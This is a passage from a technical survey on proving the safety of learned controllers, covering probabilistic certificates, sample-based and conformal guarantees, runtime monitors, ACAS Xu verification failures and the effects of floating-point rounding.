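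The logarithm also changes the margin. The original check subtracts the same margin everywhere, set by the steepest part of V. On the logarithmic scale, a step of length τ can change V only by a certain factor, so the margin is small wherever V is small. Badings and colleagues give an example with p = 0.9999, at a state where V is about 148. On the same grid, the original check would require the expected next value of V to be below −52, which is impossible because V is nonnegative. The new check requires it to be below 145.5. The grid would have to be more than 60 times finer along each axis for the original check to match that.

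Badings and colleagues reduce the work further in two ways. First, they compute tighter Lipschitz bounds by giving different weights to different units of a network. For a small example network, multiplying the layer bounds gives 10, while their full method gives the exact constant, 4. Second, their verifier refines the grid only where this can help. If V itself breaks a condition at a grid point, a finer grid cannot make the candidate valid, so the verifier sends the point to the learner as a counterexample. If V satisfies the condition there but not by the required margin, the verifier splits that cell into smaller ones.

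With these changes, they certified 99.9999 per cent on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, three of which came from the 2023 paper. Their reimplementation of the older method took 12 minutes to certify the pendulum at 80 per cent and could not reliably certify it at 90 per cent within half an hour. Controllers trained for longer tended to take slightly more time to verify, perhaps because they had specialised in collecting reward.

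### Putting the proof into the training

In the original loop, the learner trains on samples, and the proof is attempted only afterwards. *Training with Hard Constraints* combines the two steps for systems that evolve continuously under random noise, described by stochastic differential equations. Its software divides the state space into cells and computes interval bounds on V and its average rate of change over each whole cell. The loss is the sum of the largest violations these bounds allow, so reaching zero loss in training proves that every condition holds at every state. The software splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

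The table gives average run times for this method and for the logarithmic certificates. The times are only roughly comparable because the systems and hardware differ, and because the logarithmic method also adjusts the controller, while the other figures are for certificates alone.

| Method | State variables | Certified success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds to 3 minutes |
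| Badings and colleagues | 3 | 99.99% and 99.9999% (two tasks) | 7 to 8 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, in 5 runs out of 10 |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | 2 | 95% | 14 seconds to 7 minutes |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | 3 | 95% | 11 minutes |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | 4 | 95% | 71 minutes |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

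The five-dimensional proof used 342,208 cells, about as many as a uniform grid with 13 cells per axis, so splitting and merging greatly reduce the number of cells needed. The earlier method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory in three dimensions with 434,186 cells. Even so, going from four variables to five multiplied the run time by 27, and if adding a sixth did the same, the proof would take about five weeks.

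Training a controller along with the certificate takes longer. The most realistic case is the XV-15, an experimental NASA aircraft with tilting rotors. The software took just under 23 hours to produce a controller that brings a three-variable model of the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight with a certified success probability of 95 per cent. Every simulated run succeeded.

The sampling-based variant handles ten variables in about a minute and a half, using a million random states. With very high confidence, the conditions then hold outside a region that makes up at most about 0.01 per cent of the space, weighted by how the states were sampled. If they fail inside that region, the theorem gives no bound on the probability of a crash.

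### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a function that resembles a certificate. The *value function* of a controller gives the expected total reward from each state onwards, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the target and never leaves after arriving. With γ = 0.9, the value is 10 in the target, 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the resulting function falls with each step towards the target.

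Abate and colleagues prove that this works for random systems and for a broad class of temporal-logic specifications, such as visiting a zone infinitely often. One of their two ways to set the reward requires knowing which sets of states the controller never leaves, and the other requires only the specification. Both theorems assume that the controller meets the specification with probability 1, so they do not cover a controller that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. They also assume that certain average waiting times have a common upper limit.

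Abate and colleagues tested eight specifications on a small 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. For each specification, they used one controller that satisfies it and one that does not. All eight satisfactory controllers yielded valid certificates and none of the others did, and a separate program confirmed the probabilities. Because the grid has only 400 cells, the software could calculate the value functions exactly. In a continuous space, which Abate and colleagues leave to future work, a neural network would have to approximate the value functions. A small error could break the decrease condition, so a verifier would still have to check the result.

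### Certificates proposed by language models

A certificate need not come from training at all. In the system of Cao and colleagues, a language model proposes a formula for V and, where needed, one for the controller. Of the 105 benchmark systems, none of which is random, 25 have five or more state variables. The software turns each certificate condition into a separate statement to be proved and sends most of these statements to *SMT solvers*, programs that determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. It asks the solver whether there is any state at which the condition fails. There are four possible outcomes:

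- *Unsat*: no such state exists, so the condition is proved.
- *Sat*: the solver has found such a state, which goes back to the language model as a counterexample.
- *δ-sat*: a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution, which settles nothing about the original.
- *Timeout*: the solver has not finished within 30 seconds.

After a δ-sat result or a timeout, a language model tries to write a proof for the proof assistant Lean. It can write only the proof and cannot alter the statement. The software rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an added axiom, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step.

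For the certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂², for example, solvers quickly proved three of the four conditions. The fourth, that the motion points inward everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine. Only one of the solvers could handle it in that form, and that solver ran out of time. The language model's first Lean proof failed because of a missing lemma name and its second because of a mismatched argument, but Lean accepted its third.

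The full system certified 81 problems in two and a half hours. The count fell to 57 with solvers alone, 60 with Lean alone, and 63 without feedback from failed attempts. Of the final 81 certificates, solvers verified all 41 for polynomial systems, averaging under two seconds each, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean alone verified 34 of those 40, at about eleven minutes each. The success rate was lower on new high-dimensional systems (8 of 14) than on systems from the literature (66 of 80).

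Cao and colleagues also ran five older programs on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of them supports. These programs certified 19 under their own rules, some of which let a program ignore a small region around the goal or accept a δ-sat result. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked them against the exact conditions. Their own system certified 40 of the 51.

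So far this approach works with formulas, which are much easier for a solver to handle than networks with hundreds of units. Badings and colleagues note that SMT solvers do not scale to large neural networks. With random disturbances, the decrease condition would also include an average, a case the benchmark does not test.

### "Unknown" verdicts and untrusted searches

A verdict of "Unknown" can have several causes. The controller may fail more often than p allows. It may be safe enough, but the learner has not found a suitable V. Or the learner may have found one, but the grid is too coarse or the Lipschitz bounds are too loose to prove that it is valid. Even a definite counterexample refutes only the candidate certificate, because the machine is not necessarily likely to crash from a state where V does not decrease on average. An engineer can respond by lowering p, retraining or allowing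 more time.

The theorem applies to any function that meets its conditions, however it was found. A bad proposal wastes time, but a sound verifier will not accept it. (Rounding errors can make a real verifier unsound, which is a separate problem.) Cao and colleagues can therefore use a language model that makes mistakes. Of its 81 successes, 18 came only after feedback on failed attempts. Even an adversarial model could get a false certificate accepted only by exploiting a flaw in the checking software or in the statement people gave it to prove.

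The arrangement is most useful when checking takes much less time than searching. This is clearly true of polynomial formulas, which a solver can verify in seconds. For neural certificates, checking takes up a large part of the total time, but the search runs the check repeatedly. On a typical task, Badings and colleagues needed between three and ten passes of the verifier, at about 20 seconds each. Someone who distrusts the search can repeat only the last pass, using the finished networks, the model and the specification.

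## Guarantees when the system is known only from data

The certificates described so far assume that the dynamics f and the disturbance distribution d are known, but engineers usually have to estimate both from recorded data. The simplest approach is to fit a model and verify it as if it were exact. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, do this for processes that move randomly among finitely many states, such as a patient moving between stages of a disease, where a machine-learning model supplies the probability of each move. Their software can find the exact worst case over, for example, all patients over 65. But this result is exact only for the learned model, because the calculation does not account for errors in the model's probabilities. A statistical guarantee does account for these errors, so it contains two probabilities instead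 of one.

### The two probabilities

Suppose a controller completes N independent runs without a failure. If it really failed with probability ε or more on each run, the chance of such a clean record would be at most (1 − ε)^N. (Here ε is a failure probability, not the expected decrease of a certificate.) To make that chance at most δ, an engineer needs

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

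With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, N is 4,603. After that many runs without a failure, the engineer can state with 99 per cent confidence that the controller's probability of failing on a run is below one in a thousand.

In this statement, ε is the bound on the controller's failure probability, and δ is the bound on the probability that the test data lead to a false guarantee. If a thousand laboratories each ran 4,603 tests on a controller that fails slightly more than once in a thousand runs, about ten of them would see no failures by luck and issue a false guarantee. The 99 per cent is therefore neither the controller's success rate nor the probability that this particular controller is good, which also depends on how many bad controllers go into testing.

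| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Clean runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 13.8 billion |

The required number of runs, N, grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so lowering the failure rate adds far more runs than raising the confidence. If each hour counts as a run, ruling out one failure per billion hours at 99 per cent confidence takes about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would need about 525,000 years and a fleet of a thousand would need about 525 years.

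The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the runs in service, and that nobody changes the controller afterwards. The engineer must fix N in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results meet the target will issue false guarantees more often than δ allows. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 6,600 runs instead of 4,603.

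### Sampling the disturbance

A proof can reduce a guarantee about full runs to a condition on single steps, which can then be checked with data from single steps alone. The certificate V(x) = 3^(x−3) for the vehicle on a line holds as long as the chance of a step away from the target is below 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. If no more than a fifth of about 920 recorded steps go away from the target, the inequality gives 99 per cent confidence that the condition holds. The vehicle then succeeds with probability at least 80/81. The certificate with base 3.9 tolerates much less error in the estimated chance, so it needs about 138,000 steps.

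Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, develop this idea for systems whose dynamics are known. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately" to the safety probability 1 − ε. Their data are M independent samples of the disturbance. From these, software searches for a polynomial h that is at most zero outside the safe set. For every sampled disturbance and every safe state, the next value of h must be at least 0.99 times the present one, so a system that starts where h is positive stays there. If h has m adjustable coefficients, it is enough to have

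M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m).

The theorem then guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that for every starting state in the region where h is positive, the system stays in that region for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

The number m appears because the same samples are used to both choose and test the polynomial. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, testing a function fixed in advance takes 688 samples, while choosing and testing a polynomial of degree four in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, takes 4,382.

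In one two-variable example, a worst-case analysis over all possible disturbances certified 45 per cent of the safe disc. The sampled method certified 65 per cent, guaranteeing with 99.9 per cent confidence that the system would stay safe for five steps with a probability of at least 95.09 per cent. The worst-case guarantee has no time limit, but the probability guaranteed by the sampled method falls with every step, to 37 per cent after a hundred. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over a thousand steps with the same polynomial would take about 4.4 million samples.

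Requiring the inequality for every sampled disturbance can also be too strict. For a model of a jet engine, neither the worst-case analysis nor its sampled version certified anything. Wu and colleagues' second method therefore requires the inequality only on average over the samples, with an allowance for sampling error. On the jet engine, its bounds were only about 0.01 lower than those computed with the true distribution, a difference equal to the allowance. The bounds are still weak, because they cover a single step, the confidence applies to each starting state separately, and the certified probability of staying safe for that step, averaged over the safe region, is only 52 per cent.

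### Learning the dynamics safely

When f is also unknown, the machine has to run before anyone knows which runs are safe. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) start with a control plan known to be safe and extend the set of safe plans from there. They also assume that some known plan returns the machine to a place from which it can restart, and that the distribution of the machine's state changes smoothly as the plan changes, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change.

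In each round, the algorithm runs one plan many times and estimates how often the machine is in the safe region. Kernel regression then predicts the safety of untried plans from that of similar ones, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the plans already tried. A plan qualifies if its predicted safety, minus a multiple of the uncertainty, is at least 1 − ε. The algorithm next runs the qualifying plan with the largest uncertainty, and stops once all the uncertainties are small. The theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that every plan the algorithm runs meets the required safety level and that the final predictions are accurate to within a stated error.

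"Safety" has a weaker meaning here than in a reach-avoid certificate. The machine must be in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment considered separately, rather than over the whole run. With ε = 0.1, every run could still be unsafe at some point. This would happen if there were ten equally likely kinds of run and each left the safe region during a different tenth of the time.

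The theorem also needs a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, trying N plans takes on the order of N³ runs of each. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an object steered around a square with a patch of turbulence. They tried 1,000 plans, for which N³ is a billion, but estimated safety from 200 simulated runs. When they required 90 per cent safety, the predictions over the whole range of plans had a mean squared error of 0.70, compared with 0.002 when they required none. Kernel regression predicts values near zero far from its data, so most of the error probably came from safe plans that the algorithm did not try for lack of evidence that they were safe.

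### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the error of a predictor, such as a neural network that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk, without needing a model of the system. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in control. In the pedestrian example, an engineer records K walks that were not used to train the network and notes the largest distance between the forecast and actual positions in each. The engineer then sorts these K errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed miss rate α, the bound is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

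With 99 walks and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th smallest error. If the next walk comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the limit with probability at least 90 per cent. This requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 walks is equally likely. If the planner can find a route that keeps the car clear of every path within that distance of the forecast, the car avoids the pedestrian with at least the same probability.

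Very low miss rates are still impractical to guarantee, as they are for clean runs. If α is below 1/(K + 1), the position given by the formula is past the end of the list of errors, so the limit is infinite. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a billion would take about a billion recorded walks.

The 90 per cent also combines the two probabilities, because it is an average over possible sets of 99 recorded walks as well as over the next walk. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that an engineer normally has one dataset and uses it for all later predictions. For about 1 in 100 datasets of 99 walks, the limit covers less than 82 per cent of future walks. A slightly larger limit allows the two probabilities to be stated separately. With 1,000 walks, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy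 Updates*, take the 939th smallest error as the limit instead of the 901st. This limit covers at least 90 per cent of future walks with 95 per cent confidence.

Binny and Dixit tried the standard method on two simulated vehicles that had to pass each other. Without allowance for prediction error, the vehicles collided in 43 per cent of 200 test runs. With a conformal limit in one vehicle's planner, there were no collisions, but that vehicle reached its goal in only 90.5 per cent of runs because the two sometimes blocked each other.

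### When the data no longer match

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the data. Suppose an engineer collects 4,603 runs on dry roads without a failure, and the car's true failure rate on dry roads is one trip in a thousand. If one trip in a hundred in service is icy and the car fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is about 0.6 per cent, six times the certified maximum of 0.1 per cent. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that a conformal planner's safety guarantee may likewise no longer hold when the distribution in service differs from that of the training data.

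The controller itself can cause the shift. Pedestrians cross differently in front of a slow car than in front of one that accelerates. Suppose an engineer records pedestrians around a car, computes a safety distance from the recordings, and changes the car's controller to keep that distance. The pedestrians respond to the new controller, so the recordings no longer show how they behave. New recordings lead to a new distance, and the controller has to change again.

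Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from the car and used a predictor that ignores this reaction. When they computed the safety distance from walks without any reaction, the share of walks within it was nearly zero instead of the intended 90 per cent. The argument for safety no longer applies once the pedestrian's path leaves the predicted region, but a collision does not necessarily follow. In their second experiment, with six drones, every method avoided all collisions.

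The measured miss rate can be higher or lower than the rate allowed. With three vehicles that all reacted to each other, Binny and Dixit allowed a miss rate of 10 per cent and measured 40.4 per cent. In the two-vehicle test, they allowed 15 per cent and measured 0.3 per cent, so the limit was far larger than necessary.

One remedy is to add a margin for the pedestrian's reaction. If β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's controls, the new safety distance is the measured one plus β times the size of the change in controls. With this margin, coverage in the pedestrian simulation stayed at its 90 per cent target, and the distance settled at 0.78 instead of 0.54. The margin restores a proof only if the first controller is already safe and β is correct. For real pedestrians, somebody would have to justify β as a limit on human behaviour.

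Binny and Dixit instead collect new data after each change until the safety distance stops changing. This lowered the miss rate with three vehicles to 11.0 per cent, or 7.1 per cent when they also retrained the predictor. The guarantee applies only at the point where the process settles. Without retraining, further rounds made the distances change again.

Another approach is to give more weight to old data that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this requires the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each outcome, which is hard to calculate when there are many variables. Its own method avoids this problem by keeping the new controller close to the old one. Adaptive conformal prediction continually adjusts the limit in response to misses, but *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that it generally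 fails to give probabilistic guarantees for control. Adaptive conformal prediction targets an average miss rate over a long period, so many misses can still occur in a single day.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A certificate can stop being valid in service, so some researchers check it while the machine is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a way to do this. Each time a monitor observes the machine, one program computes a region certain to contain it for the next few seconds, and a verifier checks the certificate's conditions only inside that region. If a vehicle needs two seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every tenth of a second, each check must look 2.2 seconds ahead and finish within a tenth of a second. The warning then always comes in time for the vehicle to stop before it reaches a state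 where the certificate fails.

This avoids most of the computation needed for a grid over the whole state space, and the monitor does not need access to the controller. Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated it on a satellite rendezvous task. But their proof is for systems without random disturbances. It also assumes that the predicted region is correct, so a wrong model of the dynamics can make both the monitor and the certificate fail.

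Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use no model of the dynamics. To test whether V still does not rise on average, their monitor simulates a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes part of the money on a rise in V at each step. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler's fortune reaches £20. While the certificate is valid, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 per cent, by Ville's inequality. Unlike the count of clean runs, this test allows engineers to check the result after every step and stop whenever they like.

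With the simplest stakes, the gambler's fortune is the current value of V divided by its starting value. Suppose V is at least 1 at unsafe states and the alarm sounds when the fortune reaches 20. If V starts at 0.02, the alarm sounds when V reaches 0.4, well before the system is unsafe. If V starts at 0.1, the alarm sounds only when V reaches 2, which will often be too late. The monitor therefore adjusts the stakes to recent changes in V and sets them to zero when V has been falling.

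The 5 per cent limit applies to false alarms within one run. There is no limit on missed alarms, and an alarm does not mean the system is in danger. In one test, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, although the system never left the safe set.

They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating every movement command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the brakes. This stop reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 of 180 (46 per cent) to 19 (11 per cent). That result used a threshold that favours early alarms. The theorem limits its false-alarm rate to about 27 per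 cent, but no fault-free run raised an alarm. With the standard threshold, which has a limit of 10 per cent, the arm still left the workspace in 22 per cent of faulty runs. Some faults drove it out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm.

Stopping is the simplest backup, but some systems, such as a drone in flight, cannot simply stop. In the Simplex architecture, which Henzinger and colleagues also describe, a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions by the main one. This lets engineers use a complicated learned controller most of the time while proving safety only for a simpler one. The backup has to work from the state where it takes over and under the conditions that triggered the alarm. If both controllers were certified with the same wrong wind model, a storm can invalidate both certificates.

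The probability of failure with a backup is at most the probability that the alarm comes too late plus the probability that the backup fails after a timely alarm. A limit on false alarms does not bound either of these probabilities, so the monitor of Cao and colleagues can make a machine safer without restoring the original probability.

Stopping the machine also does not restore its usefulness. The robot arm completed its task in 6.7 per cent of faulty runs without the stop and 5.6 per cent with it. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the network's commands, the arm completed its task in 56 per cent of runs and left the workspace in 0.6 per cent. But they acknowledge that repeated testing and retraining cannot guarantee that an updated certificate is valid everywhere. The count of clean runs must also restart after a correction, because earlier runs tested a different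 controller.

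## What lies outside the proof

The guarantees described so far apply to a closed loop that computes with exact numbers, moves as its model predicts and has the right specification. A real machine can fail to meet any of these conditions even if the proof is correct. Some claims of verification cover only the controller, not the whole closed loop.

### A verified network and a verified loop

In the last minute before a possible collision, a device on board an airliner tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS, the device airlines have used since the 1990s, follows hand-written rules. Engineers computed its successor, ACAS X, from a stochastic model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, which gives the other aircraft random accelerations and the pilot a random response delay. The model assigns a large penalty to collisions and smaller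 ones to alerts. The engineers used it to calculate the expected penalty for every possible advisory in every state. ACAS X stores these values in a table on board the aircraft and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, needed a very large table. For an early prototype, researchers compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and selects one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. The ACAS X that regulators have accepted uses a table, but the networks became one of the first test cases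 for neural network verification. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses them as a benchmark.

The properties in this benchmark each concern a single execution of one network, and researchers call such properties *open-loop*. One of them requires the network to output a turn command if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier can check this for every input in the stated ranges without a model of how the aircraft moves. But the turn may come too late or be too gentle to prevent a collision, and a second later another network may output a command to turn back. A reach-avoid supermartingale does not have this weakness, because its fourth condition includes the dynamics.

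In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the whole loop was safe. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They had to show that no encounter starting more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart could end in a near collision, defined as the aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

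They divided the near-collision states into 1.27 million pieces and worked backwards, computing which states one second earlier could have led to each piece, then which states one second before that, and so on. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state before passing it to the network. If a chain of these states reached a permitted starting state, they replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

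The search usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

- A slow aircraft gets the order to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but it cannot get out of the way in time.
- An intruder approaches from behind an aircraft that is already moving out of its path. The system orders a turn that brings the aircraft back into the path.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second (about 1,060 km/h) has a near collision in an encounter that begins 75 seconds before the two lose vertical separation.
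- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second comes too close after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the advisory had jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to 180 degrees.

Bak and Tran were particularly concerned by the second case. Designers often simulate many encounters and compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

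The proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It covers only the version with rounding, and even 1,000 feet per second is faster than an airliner normally cruises. Just below that range, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, a near collision occurred with the original networks.

Simulation would have revealed a problem, but not its extent. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude. Across 150 million such encounters, the fastest aircraft involved in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second. When the vertical separation was shrinking, most batches contained no near collisions.

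### Safety without a time limit

An open-loop property can still be useful if it comes from a proof about motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a formal language for systems that combine a program with differential equations. An engineer defines a *control envelope*, the set of permitted actions in each state, and proves that any controller that keeps to it is safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains that one proof therefore covers a whole family of controllers.

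Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a new speed towards it at least once every T seconds, and the envelope permits any speed from 0 to p/T. At any permitted speed, the robot covers at most the distance p before its next choice, so it does not hit the wall, and the next choice again starts from a distance of at least zero. The same argument applies to every later choice, so the robot stays safe for as long as it runs. It only remains to show that the network's output lies between 0 and p/T for every p, which a network verifier can check without simulating any motion.

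Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied this to networks similar to those of ACAS Xu, except that they issue climb and descent advisories instead of turn advisories. An earlier group had already proved an envelope for this task. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked eight networks, each used after a different previous advisory. The two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failure per network, and the software took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network to list them all. In one of these regions, the aircraft has been told to climb, the network reverses this to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

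The main drawback is that somebody has to devise and prove an envelope for each kind of system. The envelope's conditions are also nonlinear, while efficient network verifiers accept only linear ones, so the software has to break the problem into thousands of linear pieces. The largest networks verified this way had 270 units. The two successful proofs assume that the intruder flies level and leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory. When Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer let the intruder climb or descend, they found failures in those two networks as well.

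The guarantee is also worst-case, so it doesn't account for how likely a disturbance is. In another test, a network that steered an airship through random wind did very well on average, but the analysis found it unsafe in large parts of the state space because of unlikely gusts. A probabilistic certificate might still have given that network a high probability p of staying safe.

### Arithmetic

Proofs about controllers normally use real numbers, while computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The same happens in the 64-bit format with 2⁵³. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order of the additions from one run to the next, so a network can give slightly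 different outputs for the same input.

Rounding can undermine a guarantee in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations may lead it to accept a false claim. Even if the verifier is right about the network as a mathematical function, the guarantee may not hold for the running network, because rounding makes the machine compute a slightly different function.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting rounding produces false guarantees in practice. They took images for which a well-known verifier had certified that no small change could alter a network's classification. For every standard implementation they tried, they found small changes that did alter it.

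Many verifiers now round outwards so that their bounds are certain to contain a network's exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds can still miss the output the machine computes, because it is not the exact output. They built networks that behave differently depending on the hardware and software that run them, and all the verifiers they tested gave wrong bounds for these networks. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the bounds would still have applied to the mathematical function.

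Szász and colleagues designed those networks to deceive, so their result matters most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier. For a controller that wasn't designed to deceive, the effect of rounding errors depends on the margin in the proof. In the lane-keeping example, the expected distance from the centre falls by 0.2 metres at the edge of the target. It would still fall with any steering error of less than 0.2 metres, and rounding errors in a small network are normally thousands of times smaller than that.

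Some proofs have no margin for error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) re-examined a cruise-control envelope that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had used in 2024. The envelope let a car close in on the one ahead as long as braking at exactly the maximum rate would still avoid a crash. The original proof was correct, but its argument fails if the car brakes even slightly less hard, and no car can brake that precisely.

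The example of the robot and the wall has the same problem. When the robot touches the wall, only a speed of exactly zero is safe, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because a small error in each cycle can move the robot forward until it reaches the wall. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert solve this by letting the robot reverse. It can then choose a speed that is safe even if the actual speed differs from it by up to some limit δ.

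The full remedy has three steps. An engineer proves that the envelope always contains an action that remains safe under errors up to δ, a verifier shows that the network always picks such an action, and another program generates code whose total rounding error stays below δ. The code uses *fixed-point* numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point, because their rounding errors are easier to bound. For the robot, a δ of 0.25 allowed code with at most 17 bits per number, which ran in 30 processor cycles instead of the 68 needed with 32 bits. For the revised cruise controller, verification took 9 minutes instead of 2, and generating the code took an hour and a half.

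The allowance can also cover imprecise sensors and motors if their errors have a known limit. Fixed-point code is an old idea in digital control. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* accounts for finite precision when searching for a controller, but only for linear systems. Bak and Tran's rounding offers another route, because if a network can receive only finitely many inputs, a program can run it on every one of them without approximating the network. The aircraft must then compute the same outputs as the computer that did the checking.

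### The physical machine

A proof about a controller usually includes a model of the controller's sensors, even if it only assumes they are perfect. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested such a model on a small racing car that drives along hallways. A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls along many rays, and a neural network turns these distances into a steering angle. The researchers verified that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a strip 20 centimetres wide. They could do this for scans of up to about 40 rays, while the real scanner provides 1,081.

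The proof assumed that each scanner ray returns the distance to the wall it hits. On the real car, some rays bounced off shiny surfaces and returned wrong distances. Covering those surfaces reduced the crashes, and the verified controllers then drove safely in about 90 per cent of runs. Ivanov and colleagues traced the remaining crashes to scanner faults as well. When they added the same patterns of faults to their simulator, the simulated car crashed too, but they could not train a network to cope with the faults.

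*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returns to the same car with a model of scanner noise learned from real scans and a filter that removes some of the noise, so verification can account for faulty readings. The guarantee then also depends on scans during operation resembling the recorded ones.

Timing is a less visible assumption. Ivanov and colleagues modelled a scanner that delivers ten readings a second, and their car reached 2.4 metres per second, so it could travel 24 centimetres between readings. One missed reading would double that to 48 centimetres, more than the 30-centimetre margin in the verified property. The robot's envelope depends on timing even more directly, because a robot travelling at the highest permitted speed will already have hit the wall if its next choice of speed comes after 1.5·T seconds instead of T.

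Like the stepwise certificates, Bak and Tran's analysis covers only moments one second apart. Two aircraft that approach each other at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.4 seconds, so even the successful proof does not strictly exclude a near collision between checks. The usual fix is to enlarge the set of states the system might occupy by the furthest it could move between steps. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) includes this enlargement in its definition of proven safety and omits it only when the controller measures and acts frequently enough.

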